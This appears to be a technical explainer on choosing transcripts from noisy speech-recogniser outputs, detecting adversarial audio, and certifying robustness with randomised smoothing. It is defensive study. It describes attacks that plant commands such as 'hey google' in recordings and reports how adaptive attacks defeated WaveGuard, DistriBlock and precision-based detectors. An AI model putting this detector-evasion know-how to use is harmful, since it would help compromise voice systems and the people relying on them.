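Both rules ignore how similar the candidates are. B and C agree on "the" and "on", and together they have 60% of the probability, but each competes alone against A. The minimum Bayes risk (MBR) rule takes this agreement into account. It treats each candidate in turn as the correct text and computes how many errors a given choice would then contain. For a candidate y, the expected number of edits is

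R(y) = Σ P(y′) × d(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates y′, and d is the smallest number of word edits between two texts. The program chooses the candidate with the lowest R:

| Choice | If A is correct | If B is correct | If C is correct | Expected edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.35 × 3 | 0.25 × 3 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.40 × 3 | 0 | 0.25 × 1 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.40 × 3 | 0.35 × 1 | 0 | 1.55 |

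MBR selects B although A is more probable. A is the better choice for a user who needs the exact sentence, because it has a 40% chance of being right against B's 35%. Someone who wants as few wrong words as possible is better off with B, because it may be wrong by only one word. The highest-score rule is a special case of MBR in which a transcript with any error, however small, has a loss of 1, so a candidate's expected loss is one minus its probability.

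All three texts have four words, so dividing by four gives expected WERs of 45%, 36.25% and 38.75%. When the lengths differ, dividing each edit count by the length of the text treated as correct suits WER averaged over utterances, while undivided counts suit corpus WER.

Choosing among complete candidates gives slightly more expected errors than voting word by word. With the same probabilities, a word-by-word vote would choose "the" (0.60), "beat" (0.40) and "on" (0.60), producing "turn the beat on". This has 1.40 expected edits, 0.05 fewer than B, which MBR chooses from the list. But the recogniser never proposed this sentence, and the speaker is unlikely to have said it.

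### When MBR returns the most probable transcript

A candidate with more than half of the probability always wins under MBR. Suppose A has probability p and another candidate is d edits away from it. If A is correct, switching to the other candidate adds d errors. If something else is correct, switching removes at most d errors, because an edit count can't fall by more than the distance between the two choices. The average change in errors is therefore at least pd − (1 − p)d, which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. In the example, A would win with a probability of about 46% or more if the ratio between B's and C's probabilities stayed the same.

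This makes MBR sensitive to overconfidence. If the recogniser had assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13 to the same three candidates, A would have won, with 1.44 expected edits to B's 1.69. Dividing the logarithms of those probabilities by a temperature of 3 and rescaling gives back about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and B wins again. Beneš and colleagues used the same temperature in Hystoc, but other recognisers may need a different one.

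With perturbed copies, the program can avoid model scores by giving each copy the same weight. MBR then chooses the transcript with the smallest total distance to the others. For 16 copies, this takes 120 pairwise comparisons, which is far less computation than running the recogniser 16 times. The rule works even when all 16 transcripts are different, so it can handle long sentences for which counting exact repeats fails.

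The unit of distance can also affect the ranking. Sharma and colleagues transcribed the same audiobooks with four recognisers, and the order of the systems changed depending on whether they counted errors in words or characters. In the example, A is five character edits from B and seven from C, and B and C are two apart. B then wins more clearly, with 2.50 expected edits, while A and C tie at 3.50. As in evaluation, the program should standardise the texts before measuring distances.

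MBR measures how far a candidate is from the other candidates, not from what the speaker said. If most candidates share an error, a candidate that contains it will have a lower expected number of edits than one that corrects it. Near-copies on a beam-search list can also skew the ranking if the program weights every entry equally instead of by probability, because ten variants of one wrong sentence would lower each other's expected number of edits.

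### Pairwise contests and ties

A tournament compares the candidates two at a time. Someone has to judge each contest, and the perturbed copies can serve as judges: each copy's transcript gives its vote to the candidate from which it differs by fewer edits. Suppose the probabilities in the example are shares of copies. These are the three contests:

| Contest | Copies that gave A (40%) | Copies that gave B (35%) | Copies that gave C (25%) | Result |
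|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | B | B wins, 60 to 40 |
| A against C | A | C | C | C wins, 60 to 40 |
| B against C | tie | B | C | B wins, 35 to 25 |

B wins both of its contests, C wins one and A wins none. MBR gives the same order, but the two rules can disagree because a contest counts only which candidate is closer to each copy, not by how much. Suppose there are two finalists and ten copies. Six copies are one edit closer to the first finalist, and four are three edits closer to the second. The first wins the contest by 6 to 4, but the second has six fewer edits in total, so MBR ranks it first. Counting contests makes sense if a few copies are badly wrong, and MBR does if the large differences are real evidence.

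In the contest between B and C, the copies that gave A are three edits from both. They can abstain, as in the table, or give half a vote each to B and C, which makes the result 55 to 45. The winner is the same either way. If the count is tied, which can happen with an even number of copies, the program needs another rule, such as taking the candidate with the higher model score. The defender should choose this rule before seeing the results.

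Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing two transcripts of close quality had a small bias, of 5%, towards the one they saw first, even though the order was randomised. Showing human judges each pair in both orders would let this bias cancel out.

The result of a contest also might not hold up with more copies, which the betting test for single words can check. Let X be 1 if a copy is closer to B, 0 if it is closer to A, and 0.5 if it is equally close to both. The hypothesis is that X averages at most 1/2. A tie multiplies the wealth by 1, so it only uses up a copy. If B's true share is 60%, confirming its lead over A typically takes about 150 copies, the same as for a word that appears in 60% of copies. The contest between B and C is closer and would take about 360 copies with the best constant stake. A tournament with 16 copies can name a winner in such cases, but it can't establish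 that the winner would stay first with more copies.

### Cycles

Pairwise contests don't always produce an order. Suppose the candidates are "call Anna today" (A), "tell Hannah Monday" (B) and "text Joanna Sunday" (C), and three perturbed copies give mixtures of them:

| Copy | Edits from A | Edits from B | Edits from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| call Anna Monday | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| tell Hannah Sunday | 3 | 1 | 2 |
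| text Joanna today | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two copies to one. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the winner of a knockout tournament, where the loser of each contest drops out, depends on the order of the contests. C wins if A and B meet first, and A wins if B and C meet first. A knockout needs only one contest fewer than there are candidates. Comparing every pair takes more contests but at least reveals the cycle.

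The program then needs a way to break the cycle. It can count wins, add up the margins of victory or ignore the narrowest victory, but none of these helps when the cycle is as symmetrical as this one. MBR can't produce a cycle because it ranks the candidates by a single number each. It can still produce a tie, and it does here, with six edits in total for each candidate. The program should probably ask the speaker to repeat the command instead of returning a transcript.

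Cycles should be less common in practice than this example might suggest, because candidates for one recording often differ in a single slot. When they do, and the copies align with them slot by slot, each contest depends only on how many copies contain each word, and comparing those counts can't produce a cycle.

### Ranks and scores from different recognisers

Ranks are most useful when the scores come from different recognisers. Each recogniser can score texts that another proposed, but the scores may be on different scales. Soniox's guide *Confidence scores in speech recognition* advises against comparing confidence scores between providers, because a 0.9 from one has no fixed relation to a 0.9 from another. Soniox sells transcription, so it has a commercial interest in how customers compare providers, but its advice agrees with the calibration results for different types of recogniser.

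Here three recognisers score the same candidates, with the rank in brackets:

| Candidate | Recogniser 1 | Recogniser 2 | Recogniser 3 | Mean score | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 (1) | 0.41 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.59 | 5 |
| B | 0.30 (2) | 0.44 (1) | 0.40 (1) | 0.38 | 4 |
| C | 0.25 (3) | 0.38 (3) | 0.35 (3) | 0.33 | 9 |

A has the better mean score because the first recogniser spreads its scores more widely than the others. B, which two of the three recognisers rank first, has the better rank sum. Rescaling a recogniser's scores without changing their order leaves the ranks unchanged, so the recognisers don't need to be calibrated against one another.

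However, ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. The second and third recognisers gave A and B nearly equal scores, while the first scored A much higher. If the first recogniser is well calibrated, its 0.98 is good evidence, most of which is lost in ranking. Ranks also give a poor recogniser the same influence as a good one unless the user adds weights, which requires testing the systems on speech with references.

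Adding a weak candidate can also change which of two others has the better rank sum. Suppose three of five recognisers rank A above B and two rank B above A. The rank sums are 7 for A and 8 for B, so A wins. Now add C, which closely resembles B. The first three recognisers rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The sums become 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, so B wins even though no recogniser has changed the order in which it ranks A and B. In pairwise contests, A still beats B by three to two.

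### Excluding transcripts before ranking them

For the same reason, excluding a candidate before the ranking can change the winner. In the voice-command example, suppose a test excludes "heater", and the program deletes C and every copy that gave it. The remaining probabilities rescale to 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B. A now has 1.40 expected edits and B has 1.60, so the choice changes from B, "turn the heat on", to A, "turn that beat down". A also wins the pairwise contest, by 40 copies to 35.

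But the copies that gave C still supported "the" and "on", and rejecting "heater" is no reason to discard that evidence. A program can prevent C from winning and still use its copies to rank A and B, in which case B wins as before. Any system that excludes transcripts before ranking the rest needs a rule for whether the copies that gave an excluded transcript still count.

### The audit and tournament of Cullen and colleagues

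*What Was That Again?* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with both stages. Everything said here about the method and its results comes from the abstract.

The first stage is a Two-Sided Atomic Audit, which accumulates statistical wealth to certify "both token existence and adversarial exclusion". This resembles the earlier pair of betting tests for keeping and excluding a word. "Atomic" presumably means that the audit handles one token at a time. "Adversarial exclusion" is less clear. It could mean that the audit removes tokens planted by an attacker or, as a much stronger claim, that no perturbation up to some size could bring an excluded token back.

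The second stage, the Rank-Based Tournament, selects the winning sequence. The abstract does not give the exact hypotheses tested or the rule for ranking sequences. It also does not specify whether the tournament ranks model scores, distances between transcripts, or audit results.

A hypothetical example, which is not the paper's procedure, shows why a system might need both stages. Suppose 16 perturbed copies of a command leave three candidates: "turn the heat on", "turn heat on" and "turn the beat on". The audit keeps "turn", "heat" and "on" and excludes "beat", which eliminates the third candidate. It leaves "the", which appears in nine copies, unresolved. In the tournament, nine copies are closer to the first candidate and seven to the second, so "turn the heat on" wins. But "the" remains uncertain, because a word that appeared in half of all possible copies would appear in nine or more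 of 16 about 40% of the time.

The two stages can also conflict. Suppose each of three candidates has one wrong word, in a different slot, and each accounts for a third of the copies. Every correct word then appears in at least two thirds of the copies, and with enough copies the audit would certify all of them. But each candidate lacks one of these words, so the tournament winner will lack a word that the audit certified. The system could insert the certified word into the winner, which risks the odd mixtures that slot voting can produce, or it could show the user the conflict.

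The abstract calls the mechanism "certification-inspired" and refers to word-level and sentence-level certifications, but it does not define what either kind guarantees. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that a guarantee from added noise depends on where the defender adds it. Noise in the waveform and noise in the features computed from the waveform support different claims, even with the same radius. A year before the pipeline, three of its five researchers co-wrote *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

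### The reported results

Cullen, Marchant and colleagues evaluated the pipeline on four recogniser architectures, which the abstract does not name. They report a relative reduction in WER of up to 55%. A reduction of that size would lower a WER of 10% to 4.5% and a WER of 60% to 27%, though a transcript with a WER of 27% would still be unusable for most purposes.

"Up to" means this is the best case. If the reductions for four recognisers were 55%, 10%, 5% and zero, the statement would be true, but the average would be 17.5%. The best result across several models or conditions also tends to overstate what a user will get on new speech, because it is usually partly luck.

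The benchmark site Wizwand lists another figure for the paper by Cullen and colleagues, a WER of 5.1% on LibriSpeech and Common Voice. The listing doesn't identify the recogniser or show whether the speech was clean or perturbed. Nothing connects this figure with the 55%, so using the two to calculate a WER before treatment would be a mistake.

The pipeline also increased recall. For transcripts, recall usually means the share of reference words that the output gets right, (N − S − D) / N. Insertions don't affect it, so "turn heat on now" has a recall of 75% against "turn the heat on", despite its WER of 50%. In this sense, recall and WER overlap:

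WER = 1 − recall + I / N

A fall in WER and a rise in recall are then largely the same improvement reported twice. The rise is still informative for a method that excludes words, because careless exclusion would remove correct words and lower recall. But recall can also mean the share of wrong words, or of attacks, that a detector finds. The abstract doesn't define the term or give the size of the increase.

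The third result is a decrease in the Spearman correlation between confidence and WER, which is an improvement, but the abstract gives no values. The correlation could have gone from −0.10 to −0.15 or from −0.60 to −0.85, and only the second change would give a user a good way to find the worst transcripts.

### Separating the gain from voting and the gain from testing

Combining several transcripts could account for much of a 55% reduction, with the statistical tests contributing little. The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline, which the abstract does not name. For Olivier and Raj's Transformer at σ = 0.02, filtering and voting without any betting tests cut WER by 57% relative to a single noisy copy, slightly more than the best case here. But the same defence more than doubled the errors compared with transcribing the unaltered audio.

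A set of comparisons on the same recordings, with the same perturbed copies, would separate the effects:

| Change from | To | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Original audio, one run | One perturbed copy | Cost of the added noise |
| One perturbed copy | Word-by-word vote over all copies | Voting |
| Word-by-word vote | Tournament over all candidates | Choosing a whole transcript |
| Tournament over all candidates | Audit, then tournament | Testing and exclusion |

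The comparison in the last row would support the audit, but the abstract doesn't report it. It's therefore unclear from the abstract how much, if anything, the accumulated wealth adds to the accuracy of the chosen transcript. The audit could be useful even without improving accuracy, because a vote alone doesn't limit the rate of wrong decisions about words.

Voting results on ordinary speech suggest that a 55% reduction would be unusual there. The Hugging Face page *Orze ASR 3Way* gives the developer's own figures for a combination of three recognisers on three sets of 200 call-centre recordings. A fixed consensus rule lowered WER from 10.23% to 9.88%, from 7.24% to 6.99%, and from 9.46% to 9.15%, a relative reduction of about 3% each time. The other two recognisers were less accurate than the main one on all three sets, which limited what they could correct. López and Luque got reductions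 of 5% to 8% with seven recognisers on difficult interviews.

These systems combined different recognisers on unperturbed audio, so their results are not directly comparable with the pipeline's. They still suggest that the 55% gain probably comes from conditions where the starting transcript was poor, such as strong noise or an attack. A user with mostly clean recordings should expect a much smaller gain until results broken down by recogniser and condition show otherwise.

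## Detecting deliberate attacks without a reference

Voting, testing and ranking can all fail when an attacker has altered the recording. If the alteration makes the recogniser consistently output a planted sentence, a vote will choose that sentence and a test will keep it. A detector scores the recording itself and flags it when the score passes a threshold. It needs no reference transcript because it measures side effects of an attack instead of errors in the text. Some detectors compare transcripts before and after a change that should make no difference. Others use the token probabilities from a single run.

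### Transforming the audio

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation g that leaves the speech intelligible. With f(x) for the transcript of a recording x,

score(x) = character edits between f(x) and f(g(x)) / length of the longer text

In one of the researchers' examples, Google's Lingvo recogniser transcribed an unaltered recording as "this is no place for you". An attack changed the output to "hey google". After four of the five transformations they tried, Lingvo output the original words again. Turning one text into the other takes 19 character edits. Dividing that by the 24 characters in the longer text gives the attacked recording a score of 0.79. An ordinary recording whose transcript stays the same scores zero.

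The five transformations were:

- reducing the sampling rate from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second and restoring it by interpolation;
- rounding each sample to one of 64 levels;
- weakening very low and very high frequencies;
- reducing the audio to its energy in 80 frequency bands and rebuilding a waveform from that (mel inversion);
- describing each 25-millisecond window by 20 numbers that model the vocal tract, then resynthesising the speech (linear predictive coding, LPC).

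Like the noise in perturbed copies, the transformation has to be strong enough to disrupt an attack but not so strong that it disrupts ordinary speech. Hussain and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that best distinguished attacked recordings from ordinary ones in a separate set, so a developer who uses their method needs examples of attacks.

### The area under the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary recordings. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary recordings flagged at every threshold. Suppose four attacked recordings score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and five ordinary ones score 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four attacks and flags no ordinary recordings, while lowering it to 0.15 catches all four attacks but flags one of the five ordinary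 recordings.

The area under this curve summarizes it as the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random ordinary recording, with ties counting half. Jia and Van hamme measured the same separation for words. In the example, the attack scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the area is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard against four attacks, using 100 clips from Common Voice. Three attacks were targeted, including one that hides the perturbation below the threshold of hearing and one built to survive playback in a room. For these three, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.93 and 1.00 with every transformation. The fourth attack was untargeted and used one fixed perturbation to disrupt any speech. Its areas were lower, from 0.91 to 0.97, because a garbled sentence differs less from the original than a planted command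 does.

### Part of the recording against the whole

The temporal-dependency check needs no transformation. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) transcribed the first part of a recording, usually half, on its own and compared the result with the opening words of the full transcript, using WER as the distance. For an unattacked recording transcribed as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half came out as "then good bye said the raps", one word off. When an attack had made the full recording read "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half came out as "he goes cancer".

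Yang and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.936 for Common Voice and 0.930 for LibriSpeech on Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser. They don't recommend a threshold, so a user has to choose one.

The check needs enough speech to split in two. In a comparison of detectors published in March 2026, it failed completely on recordings of one or two words, the length of many voice commands, and the researchers had to leave those recordings out.

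### One number format against another

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison by changing the network's numerical precision while leaving the audio unchanged. A graphics processor can run the same network with 32-bit numbers (FP32) or with either of two 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16), which round differently. The rounding rarely changes the transcript of ordinary speech, but it can disrupt a perturbation computed for one format. In attacks on a Whisper model running in FP32, every output matched the planted sentence exactly. In FP16, 72% of the outputs no longer matched it, and in BF16, 61% did not.

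The detector transcribes a recording in K formats and averages the WER over all pairs of transcripts:

D(x) = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ WER(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)), summed over all pairs i < j

If two formats give "turn the heat on" and the third gives "turn the heat off", the three pairs have WERs of 0, 25% and 25%, and D is 16.7%.

To set the threshold, Pizarro and colleagues computed D for 200 ordinary LibriSpeech recordings, fitted a normal distribution to the values, and flagged recordings whose values lay far outside it. This method requires no examples of attacks, but the normal distribution is a poor fit. For one CTC model, D had a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 1.75, apparently in percentage points. D can't be negative, so most values were probably zero and a few were far larger. A developer with plenty of ordinary recordings could instead pick a threshold that very few of them exceed.

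The researchers tested four recogniser designs, each trained in all three formats, on 200 ordinary recordings and 200 targeted attacks. The ranges below cover the three versions of each design. Noise flooding, an older detector, measures how much random noise it takes to change the output, and DistriBlock uses token probabilities.

| ROC area | Number formats | Noise flooding | Part against whole | DistriBlock |
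|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC (wav2vec 2.0) | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Older encoder-decoder | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

Changing the number format worked well on the first two designs but noticeably less well on the Transformer and Whisper, which are closer to what people use now. However, it needs only the transcripts, and it took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding.

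Pizarro and colleagues describe the effect of the format on ordinary speech as minimal, which is true or nearly true of 11 of the 12 English models. The exception, an encoder-decoder trained in FP16, went from a WER of 2.92% to 5.75% when run in BF16. Its share of sentences with an error rose from 32% to 59%, so at least 27% of ordinary recordings must have got a different transcript. A developer should check the chosen recogniser for this problem before relying on the method.

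### Token probabilities at each time step

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher, 2023) starts from the idea that an attack leaves the recogniser less certain than ordinary speech does. Planted words can still have high confidence, but DistriBlock also uses how the remaining probability is spread.

At every time step, the program computes six quantities from the probabilities of all the tokens. Four describe that step alone: the highest, lowest and median probabilities, and the entropy. The other two measure how much the distribution changes by the next step. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), where p and q are the probabilities at the two steps, and the other is a symmetrical version of it. Taking the mean, median, minimum or maximum of each quantity over the recording gives 24 possible scores.

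The best score overall was the median token probability at each step, averaged over the steps. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the median is 0.01. If they have 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the median is 0.10, because more of the probability is on tokens the recogniser did not choose. Average entropy did about as well, and the two measures of change between steps did worse.

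The simplest DistriBlock detector fits a normal distribution to one score on ordinary speech and flags recordings whose score is improbable under that distribution. The developer needs only ordinary recordings to set the threshold, and can set it to give few false alarms. DistriBlock also tests majority votes of three to nine such detectors, and a small neural network trained on 80 attacked and 80 ordinary recordings.

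The tests covered seven recognisers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with 100 ordinary clips of up to five seconds and 100 targeted attacks of each kind for every recogniser. The mean ROC area was 99% for separating attacks from clean speech and 97% for separating them from speech with added background noise and echo. Part-against-whole comparison averaged about 95% and 93% in the same tests. The extra computation took about 20 milliseconds per clip.

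A detector with an area under the curve of 99% can still miss many attacks. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 1%, the simple detector classified 91.6% of recordings correctly, averaged over clean and noisy speech. Half of the test recordings were attacks, so this corresponds to catching about 84% of them.

Untargeted attacks were much harder to detect. The mean area was 0.87 for one standard attack, 0.90 for another that removes parts of the sound, and 0.60 for a third that caused fewer errors. To catch at least half of these attacks, the simple detector had to flag 49% of clean recordings on average. Pizarro and colleagues consider untargeted attacks less threatening, and they note that a listener could easily hear the ones they tested. The weakness still matters, because even an untargeted error can do harm if it removes a negation from the transcript of a medical consultation.

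The two kinds of evidence are partly complementary. On German speech, the 2026 study measured areas of 0.86 to 0.94 for number formats alone and 0.95 to 0.96 for DistriBlock. Combining the format score with average entropy raised the area to between 0.98 and 0.99.

### How many alarms are right

Half the recordings in these experiments were attacks. In a deployed system, attacks may be very rare, so most alarms could be false even if the detector is good.

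Take a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary audio, in a system that receives one attack per 1,000 recordings. Out of 100,000 recordings, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95, or about 4.5%, are right. In general, with a share r of attacks, a share c of them caught and a share a of ordinary recordings flagged,

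share of alarms that are right = rc / (rc + (1 − r)a)

| Attacks per 1,000 recordings | Attacks caught | Ordinary recordings flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 84% | 1% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 84% |

Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct here, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. Hussain and colleagues make the same point about voice assistants, which need an extremely low false-alarm rate because they receive far more legitimate commands than attacks.

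The ROC area is a poor measure of performance at such low rates, since most of the curve covers thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose 1% of ordinary recordings score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack. The area is 0.99, but the detector can't catch any attacks without flagging at least 1% of ordinary recordings.

The published tests are also too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 ordinary recordings, its true rate could still be about 3%, because a detector with that rate would have a 5% chance of raising none. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 ordinary recordings with no false alarms. This is the easiest part of the evaluation for a developer to repeat, because the recordings don't need reference transcripts. The developer only has to be reasonably certain that nobody has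 attacked them, and they should come from the microphones and rooms where the system will run.

As with disagreement between noisy copies, an alarm does not prove an attack, but a mumbled or noisy recording that triggers one is worth checking anyway. (A certificate that covers every perturbation up to some size does not identify the cause either.)

### Attackers who know about the detector

The detection figures so far come from fixed attacks, which their creators designed to change the transcript of a recogniser with no detector. An attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to avoid leaving the trace it measures, so the detector may catch a far smaller share of attacks designed with it in mind. Tuning can also inflate the figures. Hussain and colleagues, for example, chose the strength of their transformations based on how well it detected one of the attacks in the final test.

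An adaptive test, like the one Olivier and Raj ran on their noisy copies, is therefore more informative. For WaveGuard, Hussain and colleagues ran one on DeepSpeech with increasing limits on how far the attack could change any audio sample, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767:

| ROC area | Fixed attack | Adaptive, limit 500 | Adaptive, limit 1,000 | Adaptive, limit 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
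| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

An area below 0.5 means that attacked recordings tended to score lower than ordinary ones because their transcripts changed less under the transformation. A user who took stability as a sign of safety would therefore have tended to trust the attacked recordings over the ordinary ones. Mel inversion and LPC were much harder to defeat. The perturbations had to be more than 25 times as large as those that fooled the undefended recogniser, and a listener could clearly hear them.

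The part-against-whole check was easier to fool than its inventors, Yang and colleagues, thought. In their adaptive tests, two kinds of attack almost always failed. A third reduced the area under the curve to 0.61 in one setting, but the area stayed at 0.79 or above when the detector chose the length of the first part at random. Yang and colleagues concluded that this random version was robust. Hussain and colleagues report that other researchers later fooled the detector every time and judged the original tests incomplete.

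Incomplete tests of this kind are common. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive testing. A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore still fail against another.

DistriBlock illustrates how much depends on the attempt. In the 2023 tests, adaptive attacks cut the detectors' average accuracy to between 45% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The perturbations had to be much louder, and for the German recogniser they had more energy than the speech, with an SNR of −12 dB. The 2026 study attacked similar German recognisers with perturbations at about 15 dB and still reduced DistriBlock's area to between 0.68 and 0.70. (Both studies average the SNR over short segments.)

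For the louder attacks, the 2023 paper proposes a second check that compares the transcripts before and after filtering out noise. It classified 88% to 97% of clean recordings and adaptive attacks correctly, depending on the detector. But the researchers had designed those attacks against DistriBlock, not the filter, so for the filter this was another test on fixed attacks.

In the 2026 tests, comparing number formats had an area under the curve of 0.47 to 0.48 against adaptive attacks, no better than chance. Combining it with entropy did not restore detection (0.47 to 0.64). The combination did force the attacker to add more noise, in one case with slightly more energy than the speech. Pizarro and colleagues argue that people would easily notice such attacks, but that doesn't help when a program transcribes voicemail overnight and no one is listening.

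In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a gap in defences that assume an attack is a small addition to the waveform.

### After an alarm

An attack alarm does not provide the correct transcript. Until a person or an automated check resolves the alarm, the program should keep the original audio and delay any action that would be hard to undo, such as making a payment or unlocking a door.

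The quickest response is to retranscribe the recording, using either the transformed audio, which the program already has, or a different recogniser. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, retranscribing the transformed audio often recovered something close to the original sentence if the attack was inaudible, but was much less reliable for attacks built to survive playback. In one example, the original speech was about sand pits, but the transcript of the rounded audio still ended in the planted words "cancel my medical appointment". Because a new transcript may still contain the attacker's words, it is only another candidate.

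A recogniser with a different design may be a better check, because the perturbations Xie and colleagues made for a CTC model had little effect on Whisper. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and other physical systems, lists cross-checking with several recognisers among the known defences. If such a check had the same error rates as the detector above, and its errors were independent of the detector's, flagging a recording only when both raise an alarm would increase the share of flags that are correct from 4.5% to 69%, while catching 90% of attacks instead of 95%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a noisy recording is likely to trigger both.

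Asking the speaker to repeat the command works well for a voice assistant, because a perturbation computed for the old recording may not work on the new one. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the assistant would ask for an unnecessary repeat about once in 50 commands, which most people would probably tolerate. A repeat is less useful if the source of the interference is still playing in the room, and it is usually impossible for a stored recording.

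The remaining option is to have a person check the recording. They should listen to the audio and not just read the transcript, since a planted sentence can be fluent. People can often hear the original words easily because the perturbation is faint. But at one minute per alarm, checking the 2,093 alarms in the example would take about 35 hours and uncover 95 attacks. That may be reasonable for medical notes or bank transfers. For ordinary dictation, it makes more sense to send a person only the flagged recordings that a second recogniser transcribes differently.

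## What a robustness certificate guarantees for a transcript

Attackers can often get past a detector once they know how it works. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation up to a stated size, however the attacker computed it. Certificates usually come from randomised smoothing, which uses the same kind of noisy copies as Olivier and Raj's 16-copy vote. The certificate applies to the output's stability, and for speech it covers only very small perturbations.

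### Randomised smoothing for a yes-or-no property

Let x be the recording, σ the standard deviation of the added noise, and p the probability that the transcript of a noisy copy of x has some yes-or-no property, such as containing the word "heat". A robustness certificate limits how far that probability can fall if someone changes the recording by δ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the answer for image classifiers. Their argument assumes nothing about the program, so it also applies to a recogniser. With two outcomes, it has four steps:

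1. Noisy copies of x have a normal distribution centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ have the same distribution centred on x + δ.
2. Some set of waveforms leads to transcripts with the property. We know only that copies of x fall into this set with probability p. In the worst case, it is the set that catches the fewest copies of x + δ while still catching a share p of the copies of x.
3. The further a waveform lies from x in the direction of δ, the more likely it is to be a copy of x + δ rather than of x. The worst set therefore contains every waveform up to some cut-off in that direction and none beyond it.
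4. Measured in units of σ along that direction, the copies of x have a standard normal distribution. The cut-off is then at Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The copies of x + δ lie ‖δ‖/σ further along, so they fall below the cut-off with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

After the change, the property therefore still has at least this probability, which stays above 1/2 as long as

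‖δ‖ < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certificate's radius R is 0.0128. A perturbation of size 0.005 leaves the probability at 78% or more, while one of size 0.02 could reduce it to 24%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. For any perturbation larger than R, some program with the same p loses its majority.

### From classes to transcripts

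Olivier and Raj extended this result to speech recognition by choosing a property based on WER. The defender picks a sentence s and a limit k, and the property is that the transcript's WER relative to s is below k. With f(x) for the transcript of x, the guarantee is:

Suppose a recognizer f transcribes audio x after independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ is added to each sample, and the word error rate (WER) of its output against a fixed transcript s is below k with probability at least p, where p > 1/2. If any perturbation δ with Euclidean norm ‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p) is also added to the audio, the WER against s is still below k with probability greater than 1/2. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

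The WER formula here uses the sentence s in place of a reference transcript, but s is only a text the defender chose, for example by a vote over a first batch of copies. Raising the limit k increases p and therefore the radius, but weakens the claim. With a limit of 30%, one of the four words in "turn the heat on" can be wrong, so "turn the heat off" also counts as close enough.

The guarantee covers most of the noisy copies, but not the transcript produced by a vote among them. Suppose the defender makes 100 noisy copies of an altered 20-word recording. The transcripts of 51 copies each have one error relative to s, and the other 49 all give the same unrelated sentence. If the 51 errors fall in 17 word slots, three in each, then in each of those slots the word from s gets 48 votes and the unrelated word gets 49. A word-by-word vote would therefore produce a transcript with 17 of its 20 words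 from the wrong sentence. This case is unlikely, but the certificate does not rule it out, because the majority can be very narrow near the edge of the radius.

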